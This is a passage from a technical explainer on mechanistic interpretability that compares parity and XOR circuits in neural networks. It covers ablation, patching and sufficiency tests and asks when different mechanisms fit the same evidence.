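Both descriptions fit the truth table, but the model's task can help us choose between them. The rules of Othello are the same for both players, so a model that represents ownership can use the same weights on every turn. Researchers can also test a description by changing the activations. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, conclude from such experiments that Othello-GPT's moves depend on the linearly readable board state. Marks did not run a comparable test, so his experiments do not show whether LLaMA-2-13B uses the XORs that his probes could read.

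### Even and odd numbers in arithmetic

Parity is useful in arithmetic because knowing whether an answer is odd or even rules out half of the candidates. The last digit is enough to show that a number is even, so recognising this does not require an XOR. But a sum or difference is odd when exactly one of the two numbers is odd, so its parity is the XOR of theirs. A product is odd only when both numbers are odd, so its parity is the AND of theirs.

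Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for the neurons behind arithmetic in four language models, the largest being Llama3-70B. Their prompts were arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers from 0 to 300. They replaced each neuron's activation with its value on a different prompt and measured how much this changed the probabilities of the two prompts' answers. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of the total, were enough for the model to get most answers right.

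Nikankin and colleagues then compared each important neuron with a list of simple rules. Some rules concern a range, such as answers between 150 and 180. Others concern the remainder after division by a small number, including whether a number is odd or even. If k prompts satisfied a rule, they took the k prompts that activated the neuron most and counted the neuron as a match if more than 60% of those prompts satisfied the rule. For rules about the answer, they also considered how much the neuron's output favoured the correct number. By this standard, 91% of the important neurons matched at least one rule.

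The 60% threshold is lenient for odd and even. Half of all numbers are even, so a neuron unrelated to parity would score about 50%. A neuron that fires only when the first number is a multiple of 4, with its remaining activity unrelated to parity, would score about 67%:

- Multiples of 4 are a quarter of all numbers, so they fill half of the neuron's top prompts, and all of them are even.
- The other half of its top prompts comes from the remaining numbers, of which a third are even.

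Such a neuron would count as an "even" neuron although it misses half of the even numbers. The same threshold is much stricter for rules that few prompts satisfy, such as divisibility by 8.

Nikankin and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affected the model's accuracy. For each rule, they set all the matching neurons to zero and measured accuracy on 200 prompts that the model had previously answered correctly, 100 that satisfied the rule and 100 that did not. Accuracy generally fell more on the prompts that satisfied the rule. The average fall was 29 percentage points, from 95%. This average covers every type of rule, so it doesn't show how much the odd and even neurons contribute.

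In a second test, Nikankin and colleagues chose neurons for each prompt separately. Disabling neurons whose rules applied to the prompt did far more damage than disabling the same number whose rules did not. They conclude that the models add up many small, partly reliable hints instead of following one general method. A parity-selective neuron would provide one of these hints.

Nikankin and colleagues also discuss work from the same year by Zhou and colleagues, which found that language models add using Fourier features of numbers, waves that repeat at a fixed interval as the number increases. The wave that repeats every two numbers is the parity signal, since it is +1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones. Multiplying its values for two numbers gives its value for their sum. Nikankin and colleagues accept that Fourier features matter but regard them as only part of the mechanism, and they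 note that Zhou and colleagues studied models with extra training on arithmetic.

### The parity of permutations

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, found a parity signal in models that track the order of three or five objects in a row. The input is a sequence of up to 100 rearrangements, called permutations, and the model has to give the order of the objects after each one.

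Every permutation can be made by swapping two objects at a time, and its parity is odd or even depending on the number of swaps. A single swap is odd, while moving each of three objects one place round a circle takes two swaps and is even. The parity of a sequence of permutations is the XOR of the parities of its steps, so after 100 steps it is a 100-bit XOR. Knowing this parity rules out half of the possible orders.

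Li and colleagues trained models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families on this task. Some models learned to combine neighbouring permutations into pairs, then pairs into fours, doubling the length with each layer. Others computed the parity of the whole sequence in early layers and used the doubling method for the rest of the answer.

Linear probes could decode the parity from the early layers of the models that computed it separately. In most of these models' middle layers, probes could decode the parity of the final order but not the order itself. Three objects have six possible orders, three of each parity. At around the second layer, the probes gave the correct order a probability of about one third, as expected if they could decode only the parity.

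In several of the models that used only the doubling method, parity was not linearly readable at any layer, even though probes could read the final order accurately. This can happen if, for example, the six orders lie at the corners of a hexagon, with odd and even orders alternating. A straight line can cut off any one corner, but no straight line separates the odd corners from the even ones. In the models that computed parity separately, the six orders formed a triangular prism with the odd orders at one end and the even orders at the other, so a plane could separate them.

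To test whether the models used this information, Li and colleagues changed the first permutation in a sequence. They ran the model on the changed sequence while copying in activations from the original run, for all positions up to a chosen point in one layer. Both types of model responded in the same way if the original and changed sequences had the same final parity. If the parities differed, the models that computed parity separately began to behave differently from the others at about layers 3 to 5. Restoring the original activations for only part of the sequence in those layers moved the prediction towards the original answer, but the prediction kept the changed sequence's parity because later positions had already received parity information from the changed permutation.

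This is stronger evidence than a probe alone that the model uses the parity signal, but it concerns whole residual streams, not individual neurons. Li and colleagues also caution that these results are necessary but not sufficient to establish the proposed methods.

The parity signal may come from attention. Some early heads attended mainly to the odd permutations, whose count determines the parity. In the three-object task, the clearest of these heads gave significantly more attention to odd permutations at 90% of the sequence lengths tested. In a model that used only the doubling method, no head exceeded 3%. These figures measure where the heads attend, but not how removing them would affect the model.

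The models that computed parity separately learned it before they learned the full answer. Pythia models pretrained on ordinary text tended to use only the doubling method, but some training on parity alone consistently switched them to computing parity separately. Models that did not compute parity separately usually learned faster and handled longer sequences better.

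## Testing whether a neuron matters to the output

A neuron's activation gap describes how its activation varies with the input. To find out whether the model's answer depends on that activation, a researcher has to change it and see what happens to the answer. Li and colleagues did this with whole residual streams, and the same approach works for a single neuron. In the Rule 150 model, the steps are:

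1. Run the model on rows with each of the eight patterns at cell i, and record the logit for that cell.
2. Run the same rows again, stopping at the feed-forward layer under study.
3. Replace the neuron's activation at cell i with another value and leave the other 127 neurons alone.
4. Let the rest of the model run as usual.
5. Compare the new logits and predictions with the recorded ones, separately for each pattern.

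Ablation replaces a neuron's activation with a value that doesn't depend on the current input. Zero ablation uses 0, mean ablation uses the neuron's average over a dataset, and resampling ablation uses its activation on another, random input. Activation patching also copies a value from another input, but the researcher picks that input to make a specific comparison. For example, patching could copy a neuron's activation on 111 into a run on 011.

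If a neuron's activation changes by Δ, the residual stream at that cell changes by Δ times the neuron's outgoing weights. For a neuron in the last block, this shifts the logit by Δ times the output weight, apart from any final normalisation. For a neuron in the first block, the second block's attention and feed-forward neurons compute their activations from the altered stream, so the effect can grow, shrink or spread to other cells.

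The size of the change depends on the replacement value. If the activation has mean μ and variance σ², the average squared change is

- σ² + μ² for zero ablation
- σ² for mean ablation
- 2σ² for resampling, because the original value and its replacement both vary

A neuron might have an activation of 10.1 on odd patterns and 10 on even ones. Zero ablation would change that activation by about 10 every time, and mean ablation by only 0.05. If zeroing the neuron breaks the model, later steps probably rely on a constant of about 10, not on the parity information.

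Mean ablation has a different drawback, since the mean may be a value the neuron never takes, such as ½ for a full parity neuron with activations of 0 and 1. Resampling always supplies a value the neuron does take, but that value may be inconsistent with the other neurons' activations. In the counting circuit, resampling could switch on the neuron for "at least three ones" while the neuron for "at least one" is off.

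### Experiments that compare replacement values

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, compared these methods in three language models and an image classifier, ViT. Their "neurons" were individual numbers inside attention heads, not feed-forward units. They also tried "peak ablation", which uses the neuron's most common value. The table shows each model's accuracy after they replaced a randomly chosen half of these neurons:

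| Replacement | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1% | 60.1% | 73.0% | 80.3% |
| Peak | 44.5% | 51.3% | 52.6% | 47.7% |
| Mean | 42.4% | 49.7% | 51.1% | 48.7% |
| Zero | 41.8% | 48.0% | 48.7% | 48.7% |
| Resampling | 26.0–29.9% | 17.9–27.0% | 16.1–24.8% | 39.3% |

Resampling did the most damage in all four models, which fits its larger average change. Some of the damage may also come from the replacement values, most of which were taken from meaningless inputs such as random characters or random pixels. The other three methods differed much less from each other. When Pochinkov and colleagues replaced 90% of the neurons in RoBERTa, the order reversed, with 11.2% accuracy for zero ablation and 6.4% for peak ablation.

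Morcos and colleagues found that zero ablation did significantly less damage than mean ablation in image classifiers. The average squared change can't explain this, since it is never larger for mean ablation. A likely reason is that their networks used ReLUs. Zero is a normal value for a ReLU unit, and often its most common one, whereas mean ablation leaves many units partly on at once. For a pattern detector, which is usually off, zero ablation and peak ablation are the same.

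### Ablation in circuits with known weights

The two-bit XOR circuit has the output h₁ − 2h₂, where h₁ is the number of ones and h₂ is 1 only on 11. Suppose the circuit answers "odd" when the output is above 0.5. Zeroing h₁ leaves −2h₂, which is never above 0.5, so the circuit always answers "even" and gets two of the four patterns right. Zeroing h₂ leaves the number of ones, which gives the wrong answer only on 11. Zeroing h₁ therefore does more damage, even though h₁ has no gap between its averages on odd and even inputs and h₂ supplies the whole output gap.

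Other replacement values give a different comparison:

| Replacement | Patterns right with h₁ replaced | Patterns right with h₂ replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Mean | 3 of 4 | 1 or 3 of 4 |
| Resampling, on average | 2.75 of 4 | 2.75 of 4 |

The entry is uncertain because fixing h₂ at its mean of ¼ makes the output on 01 and 10 exactly 0.5, which is a tie. A threshold of 0.4 would make both answers right and 0.6 would make both wrong, although the intact circuit works equally well with either. A ranking of neurons by ablation damage should therefore include the replacement value, and it is safer to report the change in the logit as well as the accuracy.

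The next table applies zero ablation to three-bit circuits, again with a threshold of 0.5:

| Neuron set to zero | Gap | Patterns still right | Patterns that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full parity neuron that supplies the output alone | 1 | 4 of 8 | 001, 010, 100, 111 |
| Detector for 111, one of four detectors | ¼ | 7 of 8 | 111 |
| Counting neuron c₁ (at least one 1) | ¼ | 4 of 8 | 001, 010, 100, 111 |
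| Counting neuron c₂ (at least two) | −½ | 5 of 8 | 011, 101, 110 |
| Counting neuron c₃ (all three) | ¼ | 7 of 8 | 111 |
| p₁, in the circuit that combines bits two at a time | 0 | 3 of 8 | 010, 011, 100, 101, 111 |

The size of a neuron's gap doesn't predict how much damage removing it does. The detector and c₁ have the same gap, but removing the detector breaks one pattern and removing c₁ breaks four. Removing p₁, which has no gap, causes the most damage and leaves the circuit performing worse than one that always gives the same answer.

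### A prediction for neuron 20

Since neuron 20 is inactive on even patterns, apart from rounding, zero ablation changes nothing there. Any damage has to appear on the four odd patterns. If the model normally gets all eight patterns right, the possible results are:

- All four odd patterns fail, leaving 4 of 8 right. Neuron 20 is then active on all four, as a full parity neuron would be, and the model depends on it.
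- One odd pattern fails, leaving 7 of 8 right. This is the result expected of a pattern detector, or of the last neuron in a counting circuit if the pattern is 111.
- Two or three odd patterns fail, which points to an intermediate profile such as 2, 2, 0, 0.
- No pattern fails, in which case accuracy alone doesn't settle the question.

Comparing the logits before and after removal can settle the last case and check the others. If v is neuron 20's output weight and the final normalisation has little effect, removing a full parity neuron lowers the logit by about v on each of the four odd patterns. Removing a detector with an activation of 4 lowers it by about 4v on one odd pattern and leaves the other three unchanged. Removing a full parity neuron could still make the model wrong on only one pattern, if the logit there was already close to zero, but the equal falls on all four would distinguish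 it from a detector.

An average over the odd patterns would not distinguish the two cases, because the logit falls by v on average in both. That number is the neuron's gap times its output weight, which a researcher can calculate without ablating anything. Mean ablation is also a poor choice here, because it would set neuron 20 to about ½ on even patterns, where it is normally off, and could cause errors unrelated to its usual role.

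### Testing whether a neuron is enough

A neuron can be necessary for an answer without being sufficient to produce it. One test of sufficiency is to copy the neuron's activation from a run on an odd pattern into a run on an even pattern and see whether the answer flips. Four odd sources and four even targets give 16 combinations.

When a full parity neuron alone supplies the output, all 16 flip. For the 111 detector, only the four that use 111 as the source flip. For c₂, nine flip, because copying its value from a pattern with a single 1 turns it off on patterns with two 1s.

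A flip shows that the neuron can change the answer, but not that it distinguishes odd from even. Setting the 111 detector to 1 flips the answer even on 000, where the detector does not normally fire. The result also depends on which "odd" value the researcher uses, because the detector's average over odd patterns is only ¼, too small to flip the answer. For neuron 20, the researcher should therefore record which source pattern produced each flip.

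Patching can also miss neurons that matter if the pair of inputs is poorly chosen. In the circuit that combines bits two at a time, p₁ and p₂ don't depend on the rightmost bit, so patching between 110 and 111, which differ only in that bit, can't show that they matter. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, describe this problem in a small model trained on Python code. Both prompts in each pair used the same variable name, so patching missed the part of the model that copies the name. They used mean ablation instead, which also removes information that the two prompts share.

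Liu and colleagues, who developed perturbation probing, add a restoration test to ablation and patching. They alter the input, then restore the candidate neurons' original activations and measure how much of the original output returns. There are 12 pairs of three-bit patterns that differ in one bit. Restoring a single full parity neuron undoes the change in all 12 pairs, restoring the 111 detector does so in three, and restoring c₂ does so in six. In each case, the fraction of pairs equals the size of the neuron's gap (1, ¼ and ½, respectively).

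Another way to test sufficiency is to keep only the candidate neurons and ablate the rest, as Merrill and colleagues did with their sparse-parity networks. If one neuron computes the full parity, the network still classifies all eight patterns correctly with only that neuron kept. If the network has one detector for each of the four odd patterns, keeping k detectors and zeroing the others leaves it correct on 4 + k patterns.

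Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use two scores for such tests. Let m be the model's average preference for the right answer over the wrong one, measured in logits. For a set of neurons C,

faithfulness = (m with only C intact − m with everything ablated) / (m of the full model − m with everything ablated)

Completeness uses the same formula, but with C ablated and everything else intact. An ideal circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, because it reproduces the model's preference and nothing outside it does.

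Both scores are averages, which can be misleading for parity. On balanced inputs, m is half the output gap, and in the two-bit circuit this gap comes entirely from h₂. Under mean ablation, h₂ alone therefore has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, as if it were the whole circuit. But with h₁ fixed at its mean of 1, the circuit wrongly outputs 1 on 00. Counting the input patterns that the circuit gets right would reveal this error.

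### Redundancy and compensation

Ablation can also make an important neuron look unimportant. Suppose a layer has two copies of each pattern detector, and either copy is enough for the right answer. Removing one neuron then causes no error, and neither does removing one copy of each of four detectors. Only removing both copies of the same detector causes an error.

Some training methods encourage such copies. Dropout switches off a random fraction of units during training, and Morcos and colleagues point out that a network can compensate by storing the same information in several places. The networks they trained with dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30% lost little accuracy on their training data until the share of ablated units passed the dropout rate. Beyond that point, accuracy fell much faster in networks that had memorised random labels than in those trained on real ones.

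Logits can reveal some of this redundancy. In the example with two copies, removing either one lowers the logit for its pattern, even though the answer stays the same. To test how far effects on the output simply add up, the perturbation-probing study by Liu and colleagues compared the effect of ablating two neurons together with the sum of their separate effects:

ε = |effect of both − effect of the first − effect of the second| / |effect of both|

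On Qwen3-4B, ε averaged 0.022 for neurons with measurable effects, so their effects were almost additive. This is mostly because neurons in the same layer don't receive each other's outputs. Interactions could still be larger in circuits where each neuron's effect is too small to measure.

Later layers can compensate for an ablated neuron, so even the logits may change little when the neuron matters. A later neuron may be off only because the ablated one normally supplies the same information, and it may switch on when that neuron is removed. Normalisation can also compensate, since removing one contribution to the residual stream may lead it to scale up the others. To measure how much the later layers changed the outcome, a researcher can repeat the ablation with all later activations held at their original values and compare the two runs.

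This kind of compensation is less of a concern for neuron 20 because it is in the last feed-forward layer, with no later neurons to take over. However, the other 127 neurons in its layer could still carry the same information.

A component can also appear more important than it is. In one of their models, Gao and colleagues found that the third attention layer mostly amplified a signal from the second. Zeroing the third layer's contribution raised the model's loss by 0.004 per token, but replacing it with a linear function of the second layer's signal raised the loss by only 0.0007. Most of the third layer's apparent importance therefore came from rescaling the signal from the second layer. A full parity neuron could appear more important than it is for the same reason if attention had already computed the parity.

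Tests on groups of neurons need to follow single-neuron tests. A useful control is to remove random groups of the same size, as Liu and colleagues did in their study of story-related neurons. They removed a set of 2,534 neurons from GPT-2 and limit their causal claims to the set as a whole. For parity, grouping neurons that are active on the same patterns would make sense. Large mixed groups can give misleading results because neurons with opposite effects on the logit partly cancel.

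### Whether selective units matter

Researchers have reached conflicting conclusions about whether selective units matter in image classifiers. Morcos and colleagues ablated units one at a time and compared the damage with each unit's selectivity index. The rank correlation was only 0.095 in a network for handwritten digits. In a network for small colour photographs, it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Most of the negative correlation came from the early layers.

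*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) repeated this kind of test but measured accuracy separately for each class. One of the networks sorted photographs into 365 types of place. Removing a unit that responded to beds reduced overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it reduced accuracy on youth hostels by 23% and on bedrooms by 15%. For over half of the units in the same layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10%.

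The classes that lost the most accuracy matched the images that activated the unit. This match is hard to explain by chance, although chance alone could produce some loss on the worst of 365 classes. Zhou and colleagues also found that removing more selective units tended to reduce overall accuracy less but hurt the worst-affected class more, so the two sets of results are compatible. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) describes a similar mixture, with some units important for most classes, some for specific classes and some for none.

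Parity circuits show an extreme form of the same effect. Suppose a ten-bit circuit has one detector for each odd pattern. Removing one detector reduces accuracy on its pattern from 100% to zero, but overall accuracy falls by only about 0.1% because the other 1,023 patterns are unaffected.

Removing groups of units gave clearer results. For each class, Zhou and colleagues removed units one at a time, always choosing the unit whose removal reduced accuracy on that class most. Accuracy on the class fell by 28% on average after five units and by more than 40% after ten, whereas removing random units made almost no difference.

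Leavitt and Morcos argue in *Selectivity considered harmful* that ablation only shows what happens when a network loses a unit it was trained with, not whether the network needed selective units in the first place. They therefore changed selectivity during training by adding a term to the loss that rewarded or penalised the average selectivity index.

In one network, reducing selectivity raised test accuracy by more than 2%. In another, reducing it by a factor of about 2.5 didn't lower accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by about 2%. Training for higher selectivity made every network worse. Selectivity also fell in combinations of units, so the networks had not merely moved it there.

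This is good evidence that image classifiers can work without highly selective units, but it doesn't contradict Zhou and colleagues. A network may depend on the selective units it learned, even if different training would have produced an equally good network without them.

The result only partly carries over to parity. Some neurons must have a gap unless attention or an earlier layer has already computed parity, but every gap can be small, as in a counting circuit for many bits.

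### Neuron circuits in language models

Arora and colleagues tested whether single neurons are a useful unit for explaining language models, which many researchers have doubted, assuming that information is spread over too many neurons. They used Llama 3.1 8B and sentences such as "The parents", where the next word should be "are" and not "is". For each type of sentence, they selected neurons using 300 pairs and tested them on 40 others. About 200 neurons, counted separately at each position in the sentence, gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

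Earlier work often used the output that a feed-forward layer adds to the residual stream, instead of the activations of its hidden neurons. Switching to the hidden neurons made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because the nonlinear function acts on each hidden neuron separately, which makes the model more likely to store different pieces of information in different neurons.

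They also asked the model 50 questions about the capital of the state containing a given city. By multiplying a single neuron's activation by a factor between 0 and 2, they could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state on most of the questions, such as from "Austin" to "Texas" for Dallas. So one neuron can control an answer in a large model, but that neuron is one of hundreds in the circuits they traced. The circuit for the Dallas question had 257 neurons, which they consider too many for a person to interpret easily.

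Gao and colleagues instead trained models that are easier to analyze. They forced most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. On 20 simple tasks about Python code, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same prediction loss. The circuits could do the tasks with everything else mean-ablated, and removing them severely damaged performance.

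One circuit uses two neurons to determine whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. The first is active for both kinds of opening mark, and the second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A search for neurons that distinguish the two marks could miss the first neuron, but attention depends on it to find where the string began. In the XOR circuit, h₁ is essential for much the same reason, because it also supplies information that the more selective neuron lacks.

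In early experiments, Gao and colleagues also used a stricter test that replaced the supposedly irrelevant parts with values from random inputs instead of their means. This test was much harder for the circuits to pass. The method also relies on sparse models, which need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends this work from neurons to single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models. Compute would be less of an obstacle for a model as small as the one trained on Rule 150. The parity circuit in a weight-sparse version of that model might be readable from the weights, but training could produce a different circuit from the one that contains neuron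 20.

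## When different mechanisms fit the same evidence

A set of pattern detectors and a set of counting neurons can both compute three-bit parity without error, so correct answers alone cannot show which one a model uses. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the modelling assumptions allow only one value for it. By analogy, a neural network's mechanism is identifiable if the evidence allows only one account of it.

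### Two parity circuits compared

The detector circuit adds d₁₀₀, d₀₁₀, d₀₀₁ and d₁₁₁. The counting circuit computes r₁ − 2r₂ + 2r₃. Here s is the number of ones, r₁ = ReLU(s), r₂ = ReLU(s − 1) and r₃ = ReLU(s − 2).

Several common tests give the same result for both:

- Accuracy is 8 out of 8.
- Ablating the whole layer changes the output in the same way. Zero ablation makes it 0 on every pattern, mean ablation makes it ½, and copying the layer's activations from another input gives that input's parity.
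- A linear probe on the output is 100% accurate, because the output is the parity. A probe on the hidden neurons can also reach 100% by copying the circuit's own output weights.

Observations of single neurons on single patterns do separate the circuits:

| Observation | Detector circuit | Counting circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Active neurons on 001 | d₀₀₁ | r₁ |
| Active neurons on 010 | d₀₁₀ | r₁ |
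| Active neurons on 011 | none | r₁ and r₂ |
| Active neurons on 111 | d₁₁₁ | r₁, r₂ and r₃ |
| Patterns that fail when one neuron is zeroed | one odd pattern, different for each neuron | all four odd patterns for r₁; 011, 101 and 110 for r₂; 111 for r₃ |
| Input weights on L, C and R | a different combination of signs for each neuron | 1, 1, 1 for every neuron |

The neurons d₁₁₁ and r₃ are still easy to confuse, since both fire only on 111 and zeroing either one causes an error only there. But zeroing d₁₁₁ lowers the output on 111 from 1 to 0, while zeroing r₃ lowers it to −1.

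The same confusion is possible for the other three odd patterns. Inverting two of the bits leaves the parity unchanged, so a circuit can count L, 1 − C and 1 − R instead of L, C and R. The last neuron of that circuit is ReLU(L − C − R), which is the detector for 100. So if neuron 20 fires on only one odd pattern, it could be the last neuron of a counting circuit, whichever pattern that is. The other neurons' input weights would help to distinguish the two circuits, because they are proportional to one another in a counting circuit but not in a detector circuit.

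In a trained transformer, those weights apply to the 64 numbers of the residual stream rather than to the bits. To interpret the weights, a researcher first has to find out how the stream represents each bit.

A network can also contain both circuits. Suppose a layer has all seven neurons and adds the two outputs together, giving 2 on odd patterns and 0 on even ones, with any threshold between 0 and 1. There are 128 ways to choose which neurons to keep. Of these, 19 still classify all eight patterns correctly:

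- If r₁ stays, r₂ and r₃ have to stay too, and each of the four detectors is optional. This gives 16 sets.
- If r₁ goes, r₂ has to go as well, the detectors for 100, 010 and 001 have to stay, and so does at least one of d₁₁₁ and r₃. This gives 3 sets.

### Counting the explanations of small networks

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, carried out this kind of enumeration on trained networks. Each network had two inputs, two hidden layers of equal size and one output for each logic gate it learned (a function of two bits, such as AND or XOR). The researchers looked for explanations in two ways.

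The circuit-first search tested each possible sub-network by removing all the other neurons and connections, and kept the sub-networks that still gave the right answer on all the validation data. For each of these, the researchers worked through the neurons layer by layer and listed every logic gate that fitted a neuron's activations, given the gates already assigned to the neurons feeding into it.

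The algorithm-first search began with the 56 formulas that build XOR from AND, OR and NOT within three levels, leaving out trivial variants. The researchers tried to match a formula's intermediate steps to groups of neurons. To test a match, they patched a group's activations from one input into a run on another, then compared the network's output with the formula's output after the same swap. A match counted only if the two outputs agreed for every pair of inputs.

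In one XOR network with three neurons in each hidden layer, 85 sub-networks passed. They had an average of 536 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. The algorithm-first search tested only two formulas on this network, and both fitted, in a total of 159 places. In another XOR network of the same size, 59 sub-networks passed, with 114,230 interpretations, and 4 of the 56 formulas fitted.

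These totals probably exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one sub-network, and many of them are closely related. One neuron appears both as NAND (1 unless both inputs are 1) and as NOR (1 only if both inputs are 0). Its activation falls as more inputs are 1, so the choice depends only on where the researcher puts the cut-off between low and high activation. Similarly, the counting neuron r₁ has activations of 0, 1, 2 and 3, which could stand for "at least one", "at least two" or "all three".

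Other interpretations differ only for combinations of neuron values that never occur. For example, NOR is never 1 when NAND is 0, so a later neuron that computes the OR of the two gives the same result as one that copies NAND. The list counts both interpretations. But the four formulas that fitted the second network differ in more than how one neuron is labelled, since some have more intermediate steps than others.

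The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 interpretations in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 matches in the algorithm-first search. These medians exclude networks where a search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one interpretation. The circuit-first counts are lower bounds because the researchers tested only sub-networks that left out more than 30% of the components.

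Changes to training had smaller or mixed effects:

- Teaching a network several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to four gates. Beyond that there was no significant change.
- Training to a very low loss modestly reduced the number of formulas that fitted, but not the number of places where each one fitted.
- Adding noise to the inputs nearly halved the average number of sub-networks that passed, from 52 to 29, but raised the total number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000.
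- Some networks with random weights happened to compute a gate without any training, and they also had several explanations.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could not enumerate all of its sub-networks, but 3,209 passed in its last few layers, which had only three neurons each.

One response is to prefer the smallest circuit. In the seven-neuron layer above, that would be the three counting neurons, although the detectors contribute just as much to the output. Méloux and colleagues doubt that this criterion is enough, since one extra neuron seems a poor reason to dismiss a quite different explanation, and in their experiments choosing the simplest circuits still left more than one explanation. They also consider the pragmatic option of accepting several explanations, as long as each one predicts the network's behaviour or helps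 to control it.

### Parity networks with identical behaviour

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, give an exact example of two systems with the same behaviour and different mechanisms. One is a network of four units that update together, each computing the XOR of the other three. The input is unit 1 at the start, and the output is unit 1 after two updates. Ignoring noise, the output is

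(x₁ ⊕ x₃ ⊕ x₄) ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ x₄) ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ x₃) = x₁

because x₂, x₃ and x₄ each appear twice and cancel, while x₁ appears three times. The other system is a chain that simply copies the input from one unit to the next. With noise chosen to match, the output equals the input 57.8% of the time in both systems, whatever the other units were doing at the start.

No number of input-output trials at this delay can distinguish the two systems. Recording one unit inside the network gives odds of 20 to 1 for the right system after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives the same odds after about four trials. Reading the output after one update instead of two also distinguishes them, so their behaviour matches only for one particular measurement.

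He and colleagues also trained 30 recurrent networks, which read one bit at a time, to report the parity of the bits so far. Each network had six hidden units, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. To find where a network stored the running parity, they gave it three bits, replaced the values of some hidden units with the values those units had after a different three bits, and then gave it three more bits. The swap succeeded if the network's answer matched the combined parity of the bits that produced the replacement values and the final three bits.

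The smallest set of units with a success rate above 90% had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. In one network, the set shrank from four units to three during training, with accuracy at 100% before and after. The size of the set shows how many units are enough to carry the parity, but not how they encode it, so two networks with sets of the same size could work differently.

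### What a finite number of experiments can establish

A model's inputs are usually too numerous to test one by one. This is true even of the Rule 150 model, where the three relevant cells have only eight patterns but the other 98 cells have 2⁹⁸. He and colleagues calculate how many trials a claim about a mechanism needs. They define D* as the average evidence per trial, with the best choice of trials, against the most similar mechanism for which the claim is false. If D* is zero, no experiment of the permitted kind can establish the claim. Otherwise, a procedure that is certain to confirm a true claim, and confirms a false one with probability at most α, needs on average at least

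log(1/α) / D*

trials. For α = 5%, the numerator is about 3.

For the claim that zeroing neuron 20 causes an error on pattern 111 in more than 90% of rows, D* is −log(0.9), or about 0.105, if zeroing it always causes an error. The formula then gives 28.4 trials. A direct calculation agrees, since 29 errors in 29 random rows would have a probability of 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%, if the true rate were only 90%.

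Halving the difference between the true rate and the threshold roughly quadruples the number of trials needed. One claim about a parity network was that some set of at most three units had a success rate above 90%. Confirming this took 1,280 swaps in a typical run when the best set's rate was 94%, and about 22,500 when it was 91%.

The common method of measuring every candidate and reporting the best one can lead to accepting false claims. In six small language models, He and colleagues tested claims that were false by half a percentage point. This method accepted the false claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts per candidate and 16% of the time with 2,000. Their own procedure accepted none in 3,600 attempts.

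They then tested claims about which attention heads carry the answer in seven larger models, with up to 7.6 billion parameters, and confirmed 220 of 223. One working set is enough to show that a few heads suffice, but showing that no smaller set works requires ruling out every alternative. Excluding all the pairs of heads in a model took between 100,000 and 300,000 trials or more. In one family of models with almost perfect recall of capital cities, the smallest sufficient set had two heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter version and three in both a smaller and a larger one.

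A strict criterion can sometimes identify a single location. Five of the six small models differed only in their random training seed, and in each of those five, exactly one of the 10,296 pairs of attention heads had a success rate above 90%. But sets of three heads did even better, and knowing which heads carry the answer does not explain what they compute.

### Functional and structural claims

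A functional claim is about which outputs a model gives for which inputs, while a structural claim is about which internal parts produce those outputs and how. Gray, citing Méloux and colleagues, acknowledges that several circuits can implement XOR. He makes only the functional claim that the model computes XOR, and does not claim to have found the only possible circuit. The functional claim is easy to check for three bits because there are only eight input patterns.

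Most of Gray's internal evidence also fits more than one structure. Zeroing the first block lowered accuracy by 79–87%, and zeroing the second lowered it by 100%, but removing a whole block would disable either a detector circuit or a counting circuit. The figures probably refer to the held-out pattern, because a model that always gave the same answer would still get about half of all cells right.

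Gray also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the residual stream at earlier points. XOR was readable in 0–3% of cases after the first block and in 100% after the second. This suggests that the second block completes the computation, but either circuit could be in that block's feed-forward layer.

The paper's summary goes further, saying that circuit extraction recovers an exact XOR computation from the model's weights. The evidence is the polynomial in the three bits, which Gray describes as having zero fit error. But a polynomial with all eight possible terms can match any eight numbers exactly, so it would fit perfectly whatever the model computed. The coefficients do show that the output depends on combinations of bits, as XOR requires. But because they describe only the output, they can't distinguish the detector and counting circuits, which have the same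 polynomial.

### Stricter standards for an explanation

Some researchers want an explanation to match a model's intermediate steps as well as its answers. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*, propose four tests, which they call axioms. The researcher divides the model and the explanation into the same number of steps, and supplies rules for translating between activations and the concepts in the explanation. Each test has to succeed on nearly all inputs:

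| Axiom | What the researcher checks |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | Running the explanation from the start up to a given step gives the same result as the model at that step |
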